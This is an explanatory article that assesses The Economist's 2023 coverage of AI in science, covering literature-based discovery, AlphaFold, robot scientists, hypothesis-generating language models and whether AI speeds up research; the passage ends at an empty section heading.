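# The Economist on AI and scientific discovery: the 2023 articles and how their claims have held up

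## What did The Economist publish about AI and science, and what did it argue?

The Economist, a weekly news magazine based in London, carried three articles about artificial intelligence in science in its issue of 16 September 2023. The leader (editorial), *How artificial intelligence can revolutionise science*, went online on 14 September and argued that AI could speed up discovery and might change how scientists work. The briefing, *How scientists are using artificial intelligence*, appeared on 13 September and surveyed what researchers were already doing with AI, from antibiotics to weather forecasts. An essay published the same day, *Could AI transform science itself?*, covered how researchers find ideas, run experiments and check results. The Economist prints hardly any bylines, but Abby Bertics, then its science correspondent, lists the briefing among selected work on a personal page,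 *Science journalism*.

Most of what the three articles describe is machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. An algorithm adjusts the internal numbers of the program, called a model, until its outputs match the known answers. The Economist opened the briefing with the search for new antibiotics. Researchers trained a model to link chemical structure to effect, using a few thousand known antibiotics and laboratory records of how well each had worked. They then ran the model over millions of candidate compounds and tested its shortlist in the lab. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found the antibiotic halicin this way in 2019, and another team found abaucin in May 2023.

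A large language model applies the same idea to text. Its developers train it on a huge amount of writing to predict the next word, and a model that does this well can also write, summarise and answer questions. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, made the technique famous.

Literature-based discovery means using a computer to find new hypotheses by connecting findings in published papers. In an automated laboratory, also called a robot scientist or self-driving lab, software chooses experiments, robots run them, and the software uses the results to decide what to try next. Ordinary laboratory automation lacks this loop. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, distinguishes robot scientists from platforms that screen drug compounds in bulk because robot scientists also form, evaluate and refine hypotheses, and plan each cycle of experiments individually.

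### The argument

The Economist began the leader by conceding that people had expected too much of new technologies before. In the 1850s they hailed the telegraph as a herald of world peace, and in the 1900s they said the same of aircraft. Pundits in the 1990s expected the internet to reduce inequality and end nationalism. Now Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, were predicting a golden age of discovery. The editors found this believable because they expected AI to do good by speeding up science, as new tools and new ways of working had done before. In the 17th century scientists got microscopes, telescopes and journals. From the late 19th century companies built research laboratories, which produced artificial fertiliser, new medicines and the transistor. Computers later made simulation possible.

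The editors then based the rest of their case on the difference between producing more results and changing how scientists get them. In their view, AI was plainly producing more results. By the leader's figures, 7.2% of physics and astronomy papers published in 2022 involved AI, against 1.4% in veterinary science. (The briefing cites a broader figure from the Australian science agency CSIRO: by 2023, over 99% of fields were producing AI-related work. That measures how widely AI had spread, but not how much any field's work depended on it.) The editors argued that journals and industrial laboratories had changed how scientists get results, because they let people and ideas mix in new ways and on a larger scale.

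The editors thought AI might extend both the journal and the industrial laboratory. Literature-based discovery would build on the journal by searching published papers for connections that people had missed, and even for researchers who ought to work together. Automated laboratories would build on the industrial laboratory by running hundreds or thousands of experiments. The essay likewise concluded that AI could change science by "extending and combining these two previous transformations", as quoted in a commentary on the issue by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), a former IBM executive.

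The leader and the briefing both make cautious and strong claims about AI, but the articles support only the cautious ones. In the body of the leader, the editors concluded only that a transformation of scientific practice was "feasible", but in the last sentence they described AI as "poised" to deliver world-changing results within years. According to the briefing's subtitle, AI is already making research faster, better and more productive, but a sentence in the final section begins "If AI tools manage to boost the productivity of research".

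### How far the precedents go

According to the Royal Society's *History of Philosophical Transactions*, Henry Oldenburg, the Society's first secretary, launched the world's first scientific journal in March 1665, partly to promote the new science and perhaps partly to make some money. The leader listed the pendulum clock among the results of the 17th century's new instruments and journals, but Christiaan Huygens invented it in 1656, nine years before Oldenburg's journal. Scientific journals therefore can't have contributed to its invention, though the telescope may have.

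The journal also did not arrive in its modern form. The University of St Andrews' *History of Philosophical Transactions* describes the early journal as Oldenburg's personal property, made up of extracts from letters, summaries of new books and accounts of experiments. Jisc's *Celebrating 350 years of the scientific journal* (2015) notes that nobody had yet defined the journal as a genre, and that the Royal Society did not adopt this one as an official publication until 1752. Software spreads much faster than 17th-century print, but if AI follows the journal's pattern, scientists may have the tools long before they develop the habits and institutions that make the most of them. In *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, the Substack writer cpwalker draws on the economic historian Joel Mokyr to argue that whether faster discovery keeps compounding depends on how people organise and share knowledge,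 and that cleverer machines are not enough to ensure it.

The leader's choice of cases is another weakness. The telegraph, the aircraft and the internet disappointed people who hoped they would bring peace or equality. Those were social hopes, so we can learn little from them about how often a *scientific* tool meets expectations. The microscope, the journal, the laboratory and the computer are all successes. The leader gives no examples of tools that people expected to remake science but that delivered less, or much later, and without them we can't estimate the odds. The Economist could have used the Human Genome Project as a mixed case. *Science journalism* lists an April 2023 leader in which the magazine credited the project with transforming biology and added that the hard work of getting genomics into everyday medicine was still ahead.

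In the editors' defence, the precedents do show that new tools and institutions can change science. That is enough to justify the word "feasible", but not "poised".

The analogy between the new tools and the old institutions is also uneven. If journals and laboratories mattered because they let people and ideas mix, then software that introduces a chemist to a useful contact in another field is a fair successor. A robot that runs experiments overnight fits less well, because it multiplies the experiments but removes people from the laboratory. A better basis for comparing robots with laboratories is the essay's point, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, that laboratories "scaled up and industrialised experimentation", since robots certainly could do more of that.

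### The Mind Matters reply

*Don't Expect AI to Revolutionize Science*, published in Mind Matters in November 2023, made the sharpest published objection. Its author, Erik J. Larson, is a computer scientist and philosopher by training and a fellow of the Discovery Institute, the American think-tank best known for promoting intelligent design. Mind Matters belongs to the institute's Walter Bradley Center, which openly holds that human beings are exceptional. Larson's argument does not depend on this background.

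Larson started from the issue's cover, which showed a robot under an apple tree in Isaac Newton's place, and complained that nothing inside came close to the theory of gravity. The reason, for Larson, is structural. People first discover the facts and theories of a field. Data scientists then pick out measurable "features" of that field and have a model look for new combinations of them. AI therefore works downstream of discovery, on a stock of knowledge that somebody else had to supply. And because neural networks are black boxes, whose inner workings nobody can easily read, their results are unlikely to flow back upstream and improve the theory. We get two antibiotics, and cell biology stays where it was. (Larson credits both to MIT in 2019. The briefing gives abaucin a later date and a different team.)

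Part of this was out of date when Larson wrote it. In deep learning, the approach behind most recent AI, the network largely works out its own features during training. But his main point still holds, because the training data come from existing science. Mark Girolami, chief scientist at the Alan Turing Institute in London, made a milder version of the point in the briefing, saying that AI was good at connecting the dots but less good at imagining where the next dot might go.

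The best answer is that tools developed downstream have often led to discoveries upstream. Wladawsky-Berger, citing a 2013 talk by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, gives the example of Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who in 1676 put a drop of water under a microscope and found microorganisms. The microscope contained no theory of microbes, but it revealed a fact that biologists then had to account for. The comparison is limited because a microscope gathers new observations, while a model like the one behind halicin reworks old ones. It holds best where someone tests the model's output, as the antibiotic researchers did, or where robots generate new data.

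Larson's worry about black boxes looks weaker. In the briefing, Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind admitted that the makers of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, did not completely understand how it had arrived at one important structure. Biologists could build on the structure anyway. Likewise, a microbiologist can study how halicin kills bacteria without knowing why a model picked it. Larson may also have too narrow an idea of what scientists do. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) expect human judgment to remain integral and AI's nearer-term promise to lie in helping it, but they describe much of science as a search through enormous numbers of possible questions, ideas, designs and tests.

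Larson was right that the 2023 examples included no new theory on Newton's scale. The broader forecast, that AI would stay subordinate to the thinking that adds facts and theories to a field, has held up poorly, at least in mathematics. By the spring of 2026, The Economist's *Maths enters its AI era* reported that models that had recently struggled with arithmetic were solving complex conjectures, and a proof of an open conjecture adds a new theorem to the field.

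### Obstacles, and what the editors wanted from governments

The Economist called the main barrier to AI transforming science "sociological". Scientists had to be willing and able to use AI, but many lacked the skills or training, and some feared for their jobs. The editors were encouraged by signs that specialists in other fields were picking up the tools themselves. A reader of the briefing might reasonably question whether the main barrier was sociological, since the same issue reported technical limits that training would not remove. Jane Dyson, a structural biologist at the Scripps Research Institute in California, said there that AlphaFold's predictions for "disordered" proteins, the kind most relevant to Dyson's research, were mostly garbage. Candidate drugs also still faced years of trials.

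In its leader, The Economist made three requests of governments and research funders. One was to press for common data standards, so that AI systems could exchange and interpret laboratory results. The briefing illustrated the problem with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, where each detector has its own specialist teams and nobody can combine the detectors' data without bringing together physicists from each one. Miguel Arratia, a physicist at the University of California, Riverside, had proposed using AI to merge such measurements so that theorists could try out ideas quickly.

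The Economist also called for public funding of research that joins AI to laboratory robotics, and of kinds of AI that companies were neglecting. It said the private sector had focused almost entirely on language-based systems like ChatGPT. It argued that model-based machine learning, in which researchers build explicit assumptions about how the data arise into the model, might be better at tasks such as forming hypotheses. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against dismissing language models for scientific reasoning. The case for publicly funding alternatives is separate, because it rests on companies having little reason to pay for them.

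### Whose evidence?

Much of the briefing's evidence came from the companies that made the tools. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold, whose database had more than 200m predicted structures and 1.2m users, and shared credit with the Swiss university EPFL for a system that controls the plasma in fusion experiments. The briefing also quoted two of its leaders, Hassabis and Kohli. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, built Pangu-Weather, which The Economist described as forecasting a week ahead thousands of times faster and cheaper than the standard method with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, built FourCastNet, which produced forecasts in under two seconds. GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, was the source of the claim that such tools help programmers write software 55% faster. Verseon, a Californian drug company, had one AI-designed anticoagulant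 in the first phase of clinical trials and others in animal tests. It has since put the whole article on its website.

Outside scientists also appear in the briefing as users of AI. Matthew Higgins, a biochemist at Oxford, used AlphaFold to work out the shape of a mosquito protein that matters to the malaria parasite. The Economist didn't always attribute developers' figures, though developers are often the only people who have them and can be right. It credited the 55% to GitHub but stated the weather models' speed and accuracy as fact, with no independent forecaster to confirm them. Most of the figures also describe a single task, such as producing a forecast or a piece of code, so they don't show whether science as a whole was moving faster.

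### Later coverage

Days later, on 20 September 2023, The Economist's science podcast, *Babbage* (2023), asked whether AI could change the scientific process altogether. Dyson and Kohli were guests again, along with Ross King, a researcher on robot scientists at Chalmers University of Technology and Cambridge. A second episode, The Economist's *AI for science*, followed in November 2024, with Hassabis, James Manyika of Google and Jennifer Doudna, founder of the Innovative Genomics Institute. The 2023 leader had said that AI had the potential to transform science. The notes to the 2024 episode went further, describing faster and more productive science as "probably" AI's most transformational effect.

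A film, *Is AI revolutionising science?*, came out the same month in a series called Now & Next. Mishcon de Reya's *Now & Next* (2024) reproduces the accompanying article and notes that it first ran on The Economist's hub for the series on 21 November. Mishcon de Reya is a London law firm, and the article quotes one of its partners at length on the responsible use of AI. The article is almost certainly sponsored material, although the firm's copy has no sponsorship label, and its claims should not be treated as the editors' own. Mishcon de Reya's *Creating the Future* (2019) calls the series a partnership with The Economist, an earlier film, The Economist's *Now & Next* (2019), carries the line "Supported by Mishcon de Reya", and an account on the advertising trade site LBB describes Now & Next as a marketing programme. The article repeats several of the briefing's examples and gets one backwards,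 saying that the database of protein structures powers AlphaFold, when AlphaFold produced the database.

The podcast episode on mathematics came out in about April 2026; its notes link to an Economist article of 8 April. Its guests included the mathematicians Terence Tao and Maryna Viazovska, and one of its topics was autoformalisation, the use of AI to translate written mathematics into a form that a computer can check. Researchers hope that putting the mathematical literature into a common language will help them find links between fields that had seemed unrelated. The 2023 leader expressed a similar hope for literature-based discovery in the rest of science.

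## Did the examples of AI finding new knowledge hold up?

People were searching the scientific literature for missed connections long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found one involving Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers constrict in the cold. Some researchers had linked the disease to viscous (thick) blood, and others, in a separate set of papers, had found that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Together, the findings suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. Nobody had proposed this before, according to Swanson's *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989).

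The reasoning is that if A affects B and B affects C, then A may affect C. But even if both premises are true, A might not affect C. For instance, fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter. So the method produces a hypothesis that somebody has to test.

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College soon published a test, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They gave 32 patients 12 capsules of fish oil or olive oil a day, then cooled their hands and timed how long it took for blood to stop flowing in a finger. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time rose from 31 minutes to 46. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying illness, the researchers could no longer set off an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's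 came from another disease did not benefit.

Swanson cited an early report of this trial as support for the method, and it does provide some. But the main comparison involves 20 people, and the researchers gave a different reason for expecting fish oil to work, based on how blood vessels respond to a lack of blood. The trial therefore supports Swanson's conclusion more than his reasoning. *Raynaud’s Disease (Holistic)*, from the American health system PeaceHealth, still puts fish oil in its middle category, for benefits that rest on "contradictory, insufficient, or preliminary studies".

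### Predicting discoveries from old papers

Swanson worked with a handful of concepts. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019), Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues used a program that could cover a whole field. They collected 3.3m abstracts, kept the 1.5m about inorganic materials, and trained a model called Word2vec to predict which words appear near each other. The training gives each word an embedding, a list of 200 numbers. Words that appear near similar words get similar lists, although nobody gave the model any explicit chemical knowledge.

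You can measure how similar two embeddings *a* and *b* are by the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers used a measure of this kind to compare the names of materials with the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn a difference in temperature into electricity. Some materials scored high even though no abstract had mentioned them alongside thermoelectricity, because they had appeared near words like "chalcogenide" and "band gap", which also appear near "thermoelectric". This is Swanson's A–B–C reasoning again, with hundreds of weak links instead of one strong one. The researchers treated the high-scoring materials as predictions.

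The essay wrongly says that experiments confirmed the ten most promising candidates. Tshitoyan and colleagues checked the ten against *calculations* of the power factor, one ingredient of how well a thermoelectric works. The ten averaged 2.4 times the figure for known thermoelectrics. This can't count as confirmation, because the calculations match laboratory measurements less well than the word embeddings do. Where measurements existed, the calculated power factors had a rank correlation of only 31% with them, compared with 59% for the embeddings.

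The essay also reported that the system was eight times better than chance at predicting later discoveries. To test this, the researchers retrained the model on papers from before a cut-off year and took its top 50 predictions. Those materials were eight times as likely as random materials from the same papers to be studied as thermoelectrics over the next five years. A material counted as studied if it appeared in an abstract alongside a thermoelectric keyword, even if it performed poorly. Random materials were also easy to beat. Most thermoelectrics need a band gap (a range of energies that electrons in the material cannot have), and the advantage fell to three times when the comparison was with random materials that had a calculated band gap.

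The data contain at least one real success. Using papers from before 2009, the model ranked CuGaTe2 among its top five candidates, and in 2012 researchers reported it as one of the best thermoelectrics known. Scientists took eight or nine years to suggest two of the others. The remaining two contain expensive or toxic elements, and nobody had studied them by 2019.

Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, added data on who wrote each paper. They reasoned that a discovery depends on someone being in a position to make it. A chemist who has worked on lead titanate, or has a co-author who did, is more likely to wonder whether it has some useful electrical property. Their program takes random walks through the literature. It starts from a property, jumps to a paper that mentions it, picks a material or an author from that paper, jumps to another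 paper about that material or by that author, and so on. Materials that often turn up on the same walks as the property become the predictions.

The essay reported that this doubled the accuracy of Tshitoyan's method, which was true on average for three energy-related properties. For existing drugs that might treat other diseases, the gain was smaller, at 43%. For covid-19 it was much larger. Within a year, 36–38% of the drugs the program picked had entered clinical trials, compared with 10% of those picked by a method that used only the text. The essay's figure of 40% for naming the discoverers is right for thermoelectrics and ferroelectrics, where 40% of the 50 authors the program ranked highest published a relevant discovery the following year, but in photovoltaics (materials that turn light into electricity) only 20% did.

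I would not put all of this down to knowing about the people.

 

Even when Sourati and Evans set the program to ignore authors, it clearly beat Word2vec. They suspect this is because it also ignores the vague words in abstracts. A more serious problem is that a covid drug counted as a success if it entered a trial, whether or not it worked, so a program can do well by predicting which drugs are popular with researchers.

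Sourati and Evans then had the program look instead for "alien" hypotheses, meaning materials that seemed promising based on the text but that researchers were unlikely to think of. These did well on theoretical scores, in many cases better than the discoveries scientists had published, but the scores came from physical calculations and maps of how proteins interact, not from experiments. The alien hypotheses are the most interesting part of the work but have the least evidence behind them, because an idea that nobody is likely to think of is unlikely to have been tested.

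### Language models that propose hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist, announced in 2025, uses large language models to read papers. A scientist types in a research goal, and several copies of Google's Gemini model do different jobs. Some propose hypotheses, some criticise them, and others compare them in pairs, in a tournament scored with Elo ratings, as in chess. The system then revises the winners and runs them again. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, found that across 203 research goals the ratings kept rising the longer the system ran. But the system produces those ratings itself. When human experts ranked its answers to 11 problems against those of three ordinary language models, its average place was 2.36 out of four, which was the best of the four, compared with the 2.5 expected from a random order.

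José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London ran the famous test. They study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria by building the shell of a virus around themselves. A shell needs a tail to inject its DNA, and each kind of tail fits only a narrow range of bacteria, yet this DNA turns up in many species. After years of work, Penadés and Costa had found that this happens because the shells pick up tails from different viruses. Before publishing, they asked Co-Scientist the same question, and within two days it gave their explanation as its top suggestion.

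Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. But New Scientist's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* (2025) pointed out that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the same team, about how this family of DNA "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". In 2023 the team had not realised that the shells could also use tails floating outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have found this because it did not make the assumption that was holding the researchers back. Penadés told the magazine that "everything was already published, but in different bits".

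That makes the result less mysterious but not worthless. Swanson also joined published findings, and other AI systems that the team tried failed, some even when given the answer. A better complaint is that the test was a single question, chosen by people who already knew the answer. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London told Horizons, in *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses*, that the study was more of a showcase than a full technical account, and that other scientists would need Google's help to repeat it. Access has since improved. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in May that it would start offering the system to individual researchers.

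Co-Scientist's results on liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver) are similarly mixed. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told New Scientist that the drugs it proposed were already well known for this use. Gary Peltz of Stanford, who ran the tests with some funding from Google, found that two of Co-Scientist's three picks worked in miniature lab-grown livers, while neither of the two drugs Peltz had chosen did. Five drugs are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but the system seems to have chosen well among known options.

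In September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced a finding that started from DNA sequences instead of papers. About 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours on a sequence database, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). The copies gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that write DNA from RNA), narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on 20. One of the 20 was a known enzyme next to a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. When Anthropic's scientists infected bacteria with a virus carrying the system, the repeats were copied into short pieces of RNA, so they evidently have a function.

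Nobody knows what the system does. There is no evidence that it edits genes, and the comparison with CRISPR is based on its layout. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with an autonomous discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin was less impressed by the autonomy. He noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and described such systems as good at "grunt work" when experts direct them.

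Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research had already described essentially the same finding. He had kept drafts in a private Claude account. He does not accuse Anthropic of taking his work, and says he could not prove it, but he suspects that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human guidance than the company's description implies. Outsiders can't yet compare the two sets of results. Here the match with unpublished work raises doubts about the AI's contribution, whereas in the Co-Scientist case such a match was the evidence for it. In both cases, the value of the match depends on what information the system already had.

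These cases weaken the leader's suggestion that other kinds of AI might be better than language models at forming hypotheses, because they show that language models can form hypotheses worth testing. None of these studies compared language models with other kinds of AI, so it is still unknown whether a different design would form better hypotheses.

### Proteins: predicting and designing

AlphaFold is the briefing's strongest example, and it has held up. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts that shape from the sequence of amino acids. The Economist reported that biologists could look up a likely structure in seconds, whereas finding one in the laboratory might have taken years and tens of thousands of dollars. Google's *Gemini for Science* now reports that AlphaFold has helped over 3m researchers, more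 than double the briefing's count of users.

AlphaFold does not explain why a protein folds as it does, or by what route. Pushmeet Kohli suggested in the briefing that the model might have a theory that people had not yet grasped. He may be right, but a theory that nobody can state is not much use as an explanation, and biologists still have to work out how and why proteins fold.

Jane Dyson's complaint about disordered proteins concerns the kind of answer a program gives. These proteins, or stretches of them, have no single stable shape and keep shifting between many. A program that returns one structure is giving the wrong sort of answer, and making it more accurate on ordinary proteins would not fix that. Biologists need a description of the whole range of shapes and how often the protein takes each one.

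Protein design reverses the problem by starting from a job, such as binding to a particular molecule, and looking for a sequence that will fold into something that does it. There is no natural answer to check the design against, so somebody has to make the protein and test it. Fierce Biotech reported in *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* that a team led by Doudna, who shared a Nobel prize for CRISPR, had used AI to design a new protein that binds to and cuts DNA.

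General-purpose models can now run much of this process. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Claude used specialist open-source programs to design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target. Computing cost up to $10,000 per target, which was an obstacle. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reported that by September 2026 an internal model had made more than 30 such programs about four times faster on average. It also announced a competition with laboratory tests for over 5,000 designs. In 2026, predicting the shape of an ordinary natural protein is routine, and designing a new one is practical but still requires laboratory tests to find which designs work.

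### A battery material and an antibiotic

The briefing's materials example came from the University of Liverpool, where researchers wanted a compound for better batteries. They used an autoencoder, a model that learns which patterns are typical in data by compressing and rebuilding it. The Economist wrote that the model searched all 200,000 known stable crystals in a large database and cut the candidates from thousands to five. After laboratory work, the team was left with one, a compound of lithium, tin, sulphur and chlorine.

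The magazine called this compound novel, which doesn't fit with a search through known compounds. The model must have learned from known crystals and then ranked combinations that chemists had not yet made, which is more impressive than looking something up. The new compound is a real result, but the briefing said it was too soon to tell whether it would work in commercial batteries, and that question is still open.

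Claims of new discoveries in this field need checking. According to New Scientist, Google announced in 2023 that researchers had made about 40 new materials with help from its GNoME model, but Robert Palgrave of University College London concluded in 2024 that none of them was new.

Halicin held up as a laboratory finding because it worked in tests against dangerous resistant bacteria, but it was not yet a medicine when The Economist wrote about it.

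### Filling gaps and going further

Mark Girolami warned that AI connects the dots but struggles to imagine the next one, and that fits most of these cases quite well. Swanson's fish oil hypothesis, the thermoelectrics and the stolen tails all came from combining published findings. But the warning understates what this can achieve, because combining work from two unconnected fields can reveal something nobody knew.

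The warning has held up worst in mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs in a set of points on a flat surface could be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that, as you add points, the number of such pairs can grow only barely faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. The Decoder, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026), reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Anthropic wrote that AI was solving several decades-old Erdős problems a month.

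It is hard to call this interpolation in any useful sense. The model may well have combined known techniques, but mathematicians do that too. The experts' best guess was that Erdős was right, so a system that could only follow existing opinion would have tried to prove him right.

The part of Girolami's warning that still holds is mostly about who chooses the question. Erdős posed the unit distance problem, Penadés and Costa chose the puzzle about tails, and Tshitoyan's team picked thermoelectrics. The Claude agents came closest to choosing their own question, because they decided which oddities in the DNA were worth reporting, but people had set up the search. Kohli (2026) expects scientists to move from solving puzzles to being "the architects of profound questions", which assumes that scientists will keep choosing the questions.

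The gap between mathematics and biology may also have more to do with how hard results are to check than with imagination. Mathematicians can verify a proof by reading it or having a computer check it. Anthropic's biologists have a row of DNA repeats and won't know what it is for until they do many more experiments.

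## Has AI made research faster?

The Economist's hopes in 2023 that AI would speed up research started from a worry that science is becoming less productive. Economists measure research productivity by dividing what research yields, such as economic growth or new drugs, by the effort that goes into it. Implement Consulting Group's *The Discovery Accelerator* charts this ratio from 1930, using work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues among other sources. The ratio falls as the number of researchers rises. Researchers still make discoveries, but each one now takes more people and money.

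Robots could help because they work around the clock, and the magazine reported that automation can make finding new compounds up to a thousand times faster. Ross King, who researches robot scientists, thought that much of what we need is simply more science. He is right when scientists know what to try and lack only the people to do it, but extra experiments help much less when they don't know what to try.

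### Adam, the yeast robot

King's team at Aberystwyth University in Wales built a robot scientist called Adam and published its main results in 2009. Adam worked on baker's yeast. Biologists knew that enzymes must drive certain chemical reactions in yeast, but they did not know which genes coded for some of these enzymes, which are called "orphan" enzymes.

Adam started with a logical model of yeast metabolism, covering about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals, and a general database of genes and proteins. Its software searched these for genes that might encode an orphan enzyme. Each match was a hypothesis, from which the software derived predictions. If the gene did encode the enzyme, yeast without that gene would lack the enzyme, so adding a chemical connected with the missing reaction should affect its growth differently from that of normal yeast.

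Robot arms took the chosen strains from a freezer, grew them in a rich broth, and moved a fixed quantity of cells into small wells of plainer broth with the selected chemicals added. Adam measured the cloudiness of each well, which shows how much yeast is in it, at least every half hour for up to five days. The software turned the readings into growth curves, tested whether the altered and normal yeast responded differently, and checked the result against the hypothesis before the next cycle. Adam could start more than a thousand of these experiments a day, and the study drew on 26,495 growth curves.

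Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes, and its experiments confirmed 12 that had no earlier evidence. For six others, the team found strong evidence in the existing literature that was missing from Adam's database. Of the remaining two, one looked like a mistake and the result for the other was not statistically significant.

"Confirmed" slightly overstates the result, because growth is only indirect evidence of what a gene does. King's team therefore purified the proteins made by three genes that Adam had linked to one enzyme, and tested them by hand. All three worked as predicted, but one of those genes was among the six with earlier evidence, so the team directly tested only two of the 12 new findings. The team called the new knowledge modest but not trivial, and thought the three genes might solve a 50-year-old puzzle.

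People did a lot of the work. According to the University of Cambridge, its biologists Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir helped to build the model of yeast metabolism, designed the basic format of the experiments, and studied Adam's hypotheses to see why human scientists had missed these genes. A technician added supplies and removed waste, and the team advised keeping one nearby because the system was fragile. People had also limited Adam in advance to one kind of hypothesis, that a particular gene encodes a particular enzyme. Adam showed that a machine could run the whole loop of hypothesis and experiment, but the team did not compare its speed with that of human biologists, so we can't tell how much time it saved.

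### A mobile chemist and a language model

Andy Cooper's group at the University of Liverpool took a different approach in 2020. Cooper decided to "automate the chemist" rather than the instruments. The group's robot navigates the laboratory by laser and touch, and AI uses the results of one experiment to choose the next. According to the sponsored article that Mishcon de Reya republished, the robot ran nearly 700 experiments in eight days. It found a photocatalyst, a material that uses light to drive a reaction, that was six times better at producing hydrogen from water than what human researchers had devised. That comparison was with the mixtures the search began from, so the photocatalyst was not necessarily the best known.

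In the accompanying film, Cooper said that earlier PhD students in this area would not have run as many such experiments in four years. Four years is about 180 times as long as eight days, but the comparison overstates the robot's advantage, since a PhD student also spends time reading, planning, writing and learning to do research. People chose the robot's goal and the ingredients it could mix, and in 2024 Cooper said that building in "any kind of reasoning" was still a challenge. According to Cooper, no such system had yet found anything that people could not realistically have conceived alone.

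By 2026 language models could do some of that reasoning. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotech company, connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory to improve cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without growing living cells. According to R&D World, GPT-5 analysed data, formed hypotheses and designed experiments, and the robots ran them and returned the data. Over six months the system ran about 36,000 reactions. The companies' preprint, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports a 40% lower cost per gram than the best previous method and a 27% higher yield per litre.

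The two figures overlap, because making more protein per litre lowers the cost per gram. If both describe the same recipe, the higher yield alone would cut the cost per gram by about 21%, and the recipe must also have become about 24% cheaper per litre. The fall from roughly $700 to $422 a gram is a real engineering gain.

The gain also came on a task that suits automation. The product was a standard test protein that glows, so a sensor can measure the yield directly, and the goal of a lower cost per gram is unambiguous. People chose the process, the protein and the measure of success, and they built the laboratory and its link to GPT-5. R&D World described "minimal human intervention", which implies that people still intervened to some extent.

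OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) presents iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science, which is close to King's view. In Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of the start-up Lila Sciences, argued instead that most Nobel-level discoveries are "intelligence-limited" and that brute force will produce a slightly better drug but not the next breakthrough. Both companies have a commercial interest in their answer, since OpenAI was promoting an autonomous laboratory and Lila is building AI for scientific reasoning. But Beam's distinction is useful, because the Liverpool and Ginkgo systems improved recipes for known processes, where many small trials help, and did not have to work out what was worth making.

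The gains are also smaller for larger pieces of work. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, and the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2m experiments a week. But the Swiss firm Roche said in March 2026 that AI had made development of a cancer drug candidate 25% faster, which is useful but far less than a hundredfold gain.

### Why a faster step may not mean a faster project

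Suppose a project takes 100 days and forming hypotheses takes 20 of them. If AI makes that step ten times faster, the 20 days become two and the project takes 82 days. If AI makes it a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over 80 days, because the other steps take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a share *p* of a project and becomes *s* times faster, the project takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of its original time.

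In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth borrows a comparison with adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay. In biology, the delay usually comes from experiments. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Fang, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) point out that each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, and they describe the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back as "still often anecdotal".

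The arithmetic leaves out the time that better hypotheses would save on testing. Brad Ringeisen, who runs the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, complained to Scientific American of failing 90% of the time. At that rate, a team needs ten attempts on average for each success. If AI chose ideas well enough to cut the failure rate to 80%, the team would need only five, so testing would take half as long even though each test was no faster. If the 80 days in the example are all spent on testing, the project would drop to 60 days, a much bigger saving than from forming hypotheses a thousand times faster.

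So the quality of AI's ideas matters more than how quickly it produces them. Ringeisen's institute makes a similar choice. It prefers to build a more precise model of the disease, so that fewer experiments fail, rather than automate and run far more experiments at the same failure rate.

### What scientists report

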